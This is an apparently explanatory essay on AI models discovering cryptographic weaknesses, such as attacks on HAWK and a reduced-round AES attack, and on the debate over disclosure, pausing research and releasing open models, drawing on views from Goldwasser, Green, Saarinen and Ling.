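
Announcing a weakness without giving details still helps attackers a little, because they then know there is something to find. But users are unlikely to spend money on replacing an algorithm unless someone tells them it is at risk.

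The companies' choice to warn people but withhold the method seems reasonable, since they say NIST's post-quantum standards don't share the weaknesses. The case for secrecy will weaken as more users switch to those standards. Cryptographers will eventually need the details to check whether other schemes have the same weaknesses.

The June executive order calls for a rule requiring federal contractors to accept reports of cryptographic vulnerabilities, such as missing encryption or unapproved algorithms. These are problems with how a product uses cryptography, and the order has no equivalent for a company that discovers a break in the algorithm itself.

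### Should the research slow down?

The security case for restricting research rests on how long it takes to replace a primitive. Once an attack is published, every capable adversary can use it, but defenders may need years to respond and can't protect data that adversaries have already recorded. Keeping an attack secret is riskier than leaving it undiscovered, because it can leak or be stolen. Pausing research for a few years would let many organisations replace a vulnerable primitive before anyone finds the attack.

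Several news organisations report that the NSA asked AI companies for such a pause, though Barrett reports that the agency disputes this. VandeHei compares the NSA's reported efforts to "a secret regulatory regime." Such secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to challenge a decision. The NSA also collects foreign intelligence, so it can benefit from weaknesses in other countries' encryption, but in this case it has publicly urged people to replace the vulnerable algorithms.

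Goldwasser welcomes careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories, so slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding the same attacks. Events in 2026 support her argument. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, and their models produced attacks on HAWK within weeks of each other. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

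A pause in research would work if the companies that paused were years ahead of everyone else, because it only has to last until most users have switched algorithms. The HAWK attacks suggest that the lead may be only weeks or months. The case for delaying publication is therefore stronger than the case for stopping the research, because defenders can still learn which algorithms to replace.

Matthew Green thinks AI has become good at cryptanalysis at an almost ideal time, because people are already replacing their public-key algorithms. A flaw found in a candidate now does far less harm than the same flaw found after the switch. Green wrote this in July and acknowledged that AI might undermine all the hard problems that public-key cryptography relies on.

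The timing now looks less fortunate. The December weaknesses affect cryptography that people still use, and Anthropic's lattice algorithm has reduced confidence in the schemes that are replacing it. The timing is also bad for data that adversaries have already collected. But Green is still right that a later discovery would be worse, since many users have not yet chosen their new algorithms.

Saarinen wants powerful open models for mathematics and cryptography, and he thinks open science should resist corporate and government control. He likens the politics of closed American models to the US government's efforts to control the spread of cryptography in the 1990s. He also argues that security improves because "AI can't find bugs that aren't there." Each flaw that defenders find and fix leaves one fewer for attackers to find.

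This argument is convincing for candidate schemes and software, which people can fix quickly, but less so for a deployed primitive, because attackers could exploit a flaw for years while users switch to a replacement. Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. A possible compromise is to delay releasing open models so that defenders can use the strongest models first, but this helps only if those defenders have access to the closed models.

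Cong Ling, one of the researchers behind the "Guessing Game" attack on HAWK, is more worried about what the models will find. In a message to NIST's forum on 30 July, which Saarinen quotes, Ling wrote that AI had "beaten humans at cryptanalysis." He described a possible crisis in which AI breaks every cryptosystem humans have designed. Ling said AI had outpaced his group twice on HAWK.

Ling presented the crisis as a worst case, and the public results are still far from it. Nobody can run the HAWK attack at the proposed sizes, and the AES attack doesn't work on the full cipher. But public-key cryptography relies on a few hard problems, and breaking several of them would be a crisis even if AES remained secure.

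The possibility of a crisis is also a reason to look for new foundations. Knodel quotes Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a member of the review group, who wants considerable resources put into both attacking today's assumptions and finding more robust ones. Saarinen expects AI to help prove new schemes secure but thinks some of the proofs may be too complex for humans to understand.
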